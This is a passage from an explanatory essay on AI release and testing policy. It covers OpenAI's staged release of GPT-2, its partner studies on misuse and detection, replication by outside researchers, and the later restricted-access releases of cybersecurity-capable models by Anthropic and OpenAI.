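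Clark had asked for new research funding and a larger role for NIST, and the law partly met both requests. This does not show that he influenced it, because Jim Baird had announced the committee's plan to legislate before Clark spoke, and the Senate bill was already a month old.

In December 2019, NIST came closest to the testing Clark wanted when it published results for more than a hundred face recognition systems, broken down by demographic group. According to Whittlestone and Clark, NIST found significant differences in performance and added 1,200 pages of technical analysis on individual systems. But this was a periodic audit of one technology, and Clark had asked for continuous tests of many. NIST had worked on measuring face recognition before he testified, so the audit is not evidence of his influence.

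Federal agencies became more open about their own use of AI. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told agencies to list their uses of AI and publish the lists where they could. The order excluded national security systems, research and AI built into common commercial products. A list of uses would have helped Clark and his colleagues at the AI Index, but it does not show how well a system works or for whom it fails.

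The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models, including for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A body that already does this work can compare each new model with earlier ones, which was the point of Clark's answer to Beyer. But it may need more access than Whittlestone and Clark had proposed, because an ordinary customer cannot switch off a model's safeguards to find out what the model can do without them.

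In the United States, government testers needed companies' consent for special access to their models. Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI test its models before and after release, and in September 2025 Clark still described the agreement as voluntary. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), which had a subtitle on an AI Safety Institute and testbeds, proposed a firmer legal basis for such work. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill, covered standards, metrics and evaluation tools, also on a voluntary basis.

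*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that companies should be required to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and that whistleblowers should have legal protection, which Whittaker had asked for in 2019. The paper also warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Compulsory reporting would not fix that, but it would stop a company from hiding a dangerous model by declining to have it tested.

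## The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, a language model that it thought people might misuse. Clark explained the decision to the House Intelligence Committee on 13 June 2019, at a hearing on deepfakes and other manipulated media. For what he told Congress about GPT-2, this section uses his statement from that hearing, not his 26 June testimony to the Science Committee.

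### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 continues text that a person has started. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. To write an article, the program calculates which words are likely to follow the opening, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The largest version had 1.5 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

GPT-2 also picked up abilities that nobody had specifically trained it for. Clark listed crude translation, summarising articles and answering basic questions. The program tended to continue in the style of the opening text it was given, such as a news report. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable, and that the program sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

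Clark told the committee that people might use GPT-2 to produce fake news, impersonate someone who had written a lot online, or write "troll-grade propaganda" for social networks. In February OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

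Clark also acknowledged that OpenAI did not know "how to systematically generate evidence about the nature of this threat", or how to weigh the threat against the model's value to science. OpenAI still chose caution, partly to get researchers to discuss publication norms, meaning their shared expectations about what to publish and when.

### Staged release and partnerships

Clark described two ways of learning more. In a *staged release*, OpenAI would publish small versions first and watch how people used them before deciding whether to publish larger ones. In *partnerships*, it would share the larger versions privately with outside researchers, who would study possible misuse and defences against it.

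| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report and a detector |

Early documents list the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months, and did not present that month's release as the first of several. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

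A weakness of staged release is that harmless use of a small version is limited evidence about a large one. OpenAI feared GPT-2 because it wrote coherently, and the small versions wrote less coherently. OpenAI meant its partnerships to fill this gap. Cornell University was to study whether people believed the text; the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, how extremists might use it; the University of Oregon, its biases; and the University of Texas at Austin, how to detect it.

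OpenAI's terms allowed partners to use the model only for an agreed purpose and required them to report every four weeks and submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Still, a company that chooses its own examiners may choose friendly ones, and examiners may soften their findings to keep their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

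### What the studies found

OpenAI and its partners published their results in November in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Clark was a co-author, so the people who had designed the release were also assessing it. The paper included two surveys by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch on whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2.

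For the first survey, the researchers picked the three or four most readable of 20 stories from each version. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the rate was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for genuine *New York Times* articles.

Someone flooding a website with propaganda would probably not pick stories by hand, so the second survey left out that step. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of one *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and subtracted 2 to get a score from 1 to 10.

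The average credibility score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Some readers noticed errors but still trusted a story because it seemed plausible, and nobody suggested that a machine had written it.

The difference in credibility between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the gain seemed low. The full model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had already published, and 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version. Comparing it with the 774-million version was right for deciding on the last step, but over a staged release, increases in risk that each look small can add up to a large one.

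The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts and *fine-tuned*, or further trained, a separate copy of the model on each set. They generated about 50 passages from each copy with the same opening phrase, then compared the vocabulary and sorted the passages by topic. The passages mostly fell into separate ideological groups, although one from the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam. This showed that GPT-2 could produce propaganda with a consistent viewpoint, but the researchers had not yet tested whether it would persuade anyone.

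They also ran the passages through a detector built for Grover, a similar language model. The detector missed most of the fine-tuned text but was right about human writing nearly 100% of the time. The researchers therefore argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, investigators would have reason to be suspicious. That argument depends on the detector's exact error rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would also flag about 1% of an innocent network's posts.

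OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate at distinguishing the full model's text from human writing, in a test with equal numbers of samples from each. That would not be enough on a real website. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to about 9%. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

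OpenAI also looked for misuse on public websites and forums. It found people discussing misuse, but no working tools and no clear sharing of malicious code. OpenAI thought the media attention after its announcement had caused the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning.

This was reassuring about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for states, were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model and were harder to observe. Nine months of monitoring had therefore produced the least evidence about these groups. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

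### Replication and the criticism

Staged release could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model first. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and describes several of these efforts.

In June 2019, the month of both hearings, a student in Germany named Connor Leahy announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Clark explained to him how propagandists might use it, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous systems would need a norm that let them take their time. Leahy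 changed his mind at once. His copy was in any case much weaker than the original.

On 20 August OpenAI announced that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as graduate students at Brown University, released one. They had used free computing from Google worth about $500,000, but Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released its own full model in November, when anyone could already download a similar one.

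Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful in this case because the work was "very easily replicable". Events largely support her, although Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed public access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. He calls the release a partial success.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, welcomed a gradual release process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had at first withheld the larger versions of Grover. Leahy's case supports Etzioni's doubt, since the mystique OpenAI had created around GPT-2 helped draw Leahy to the project.

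Other researchers objected to the loss of openness. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's director of machine learning research, joined OpenAI researchers in a live discussion on *This Week in ML and AI*. According to VentureBeat, she argued that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious users. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on defences more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for identifying their own output.

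OpenAI's results partly contradict Cohen. Its best detector was built on RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and worked better than a version of GPT-2 of the same size. Researchers could train such a detector without access to GPT-2, using the sample outputs OpenAI had published in May. But they needed the model itself for studies like Middlebury's, and OpenAI had only four partners. Gokaslan and Cohen had wanted to study GPT-2 and built their copy after failing to get access, so in their case withholding the model from researchers led directly to its spread.

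OpenAI answered that the staged release of GPT-2 was practice for stronger models. In November it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it was finishing the process to give developers of "future powerful models" a test case. Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and had to create them where none existed.

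This is a better defence than the claim that OpenAI had withheld a dangerous tool. Huyen also thought the release might set a useful precedent, and some companies followed it. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs held back larger models in line with OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. Nvidia held back a model with 8.3 billion parameters, and an OpenAI employee attributed this to fear of bad publicity. A norm that companies follow to avoid criticism can still slow a release, but it may not last once the criticism fades or the model becomes valuable.

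### From published weights to restricted access

OpenAI offered GPT-3 as a hosted service in 2020 instead of repeating the staged release. It kept the *weights*, the trained parameters needed to run the model, on its own computers and let customers send in text. This suited its new commercial plans and gave it more control. OpenAI could monitor how customers used the model and cut off those who abused it, whereas a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

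A company can also offer hosted access as a stage before publishing a model's weights, if it keeps the weights secure. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

In 2026 developers restricted access further. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Willison reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Anthropic did not offer it to the public, but shared it with more than 40 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar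 tools (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026).

Anthropic gave its strongest model to selected defenders and published no weights, whereas OpenAI had first given everyone a weak version of GPT-2. Anthropic's approach was closer to OpenAI's partnerships, except that OpenAI's partners studied the model and Anthropic's used it to fix their software. Anthropic also had much better evidence of danger than Clark had in 2019, because developers can check and repair security flaws.

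Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it wanted to make similar capabilities generally available but had not yet developed strong enough safeguards. The next stage therefore depended on safeguards, not on a larger model. By October, security professionals could apply for three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It planned to release its Astra model widely but to limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. The plan was still staged, but by capability and user instead of by model size.

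On 5 December 2026 the two companies withheld knowledge as well as access. Their "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. Anthropic had been far more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained two attacks in detail, but neither affected any system in use.

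A staged release lets outsiders study a weaker version of what the developer is withholding. The December statement included no such version, and there may be no safe way to publish part of an attack, since a partial description could help someone work out the rest. Huyen's objection about replication still applies, because if two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third might too. Secrecy can give people time to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and both companies moved up their own deadlines for switching to newer standards to the first half of 2027.
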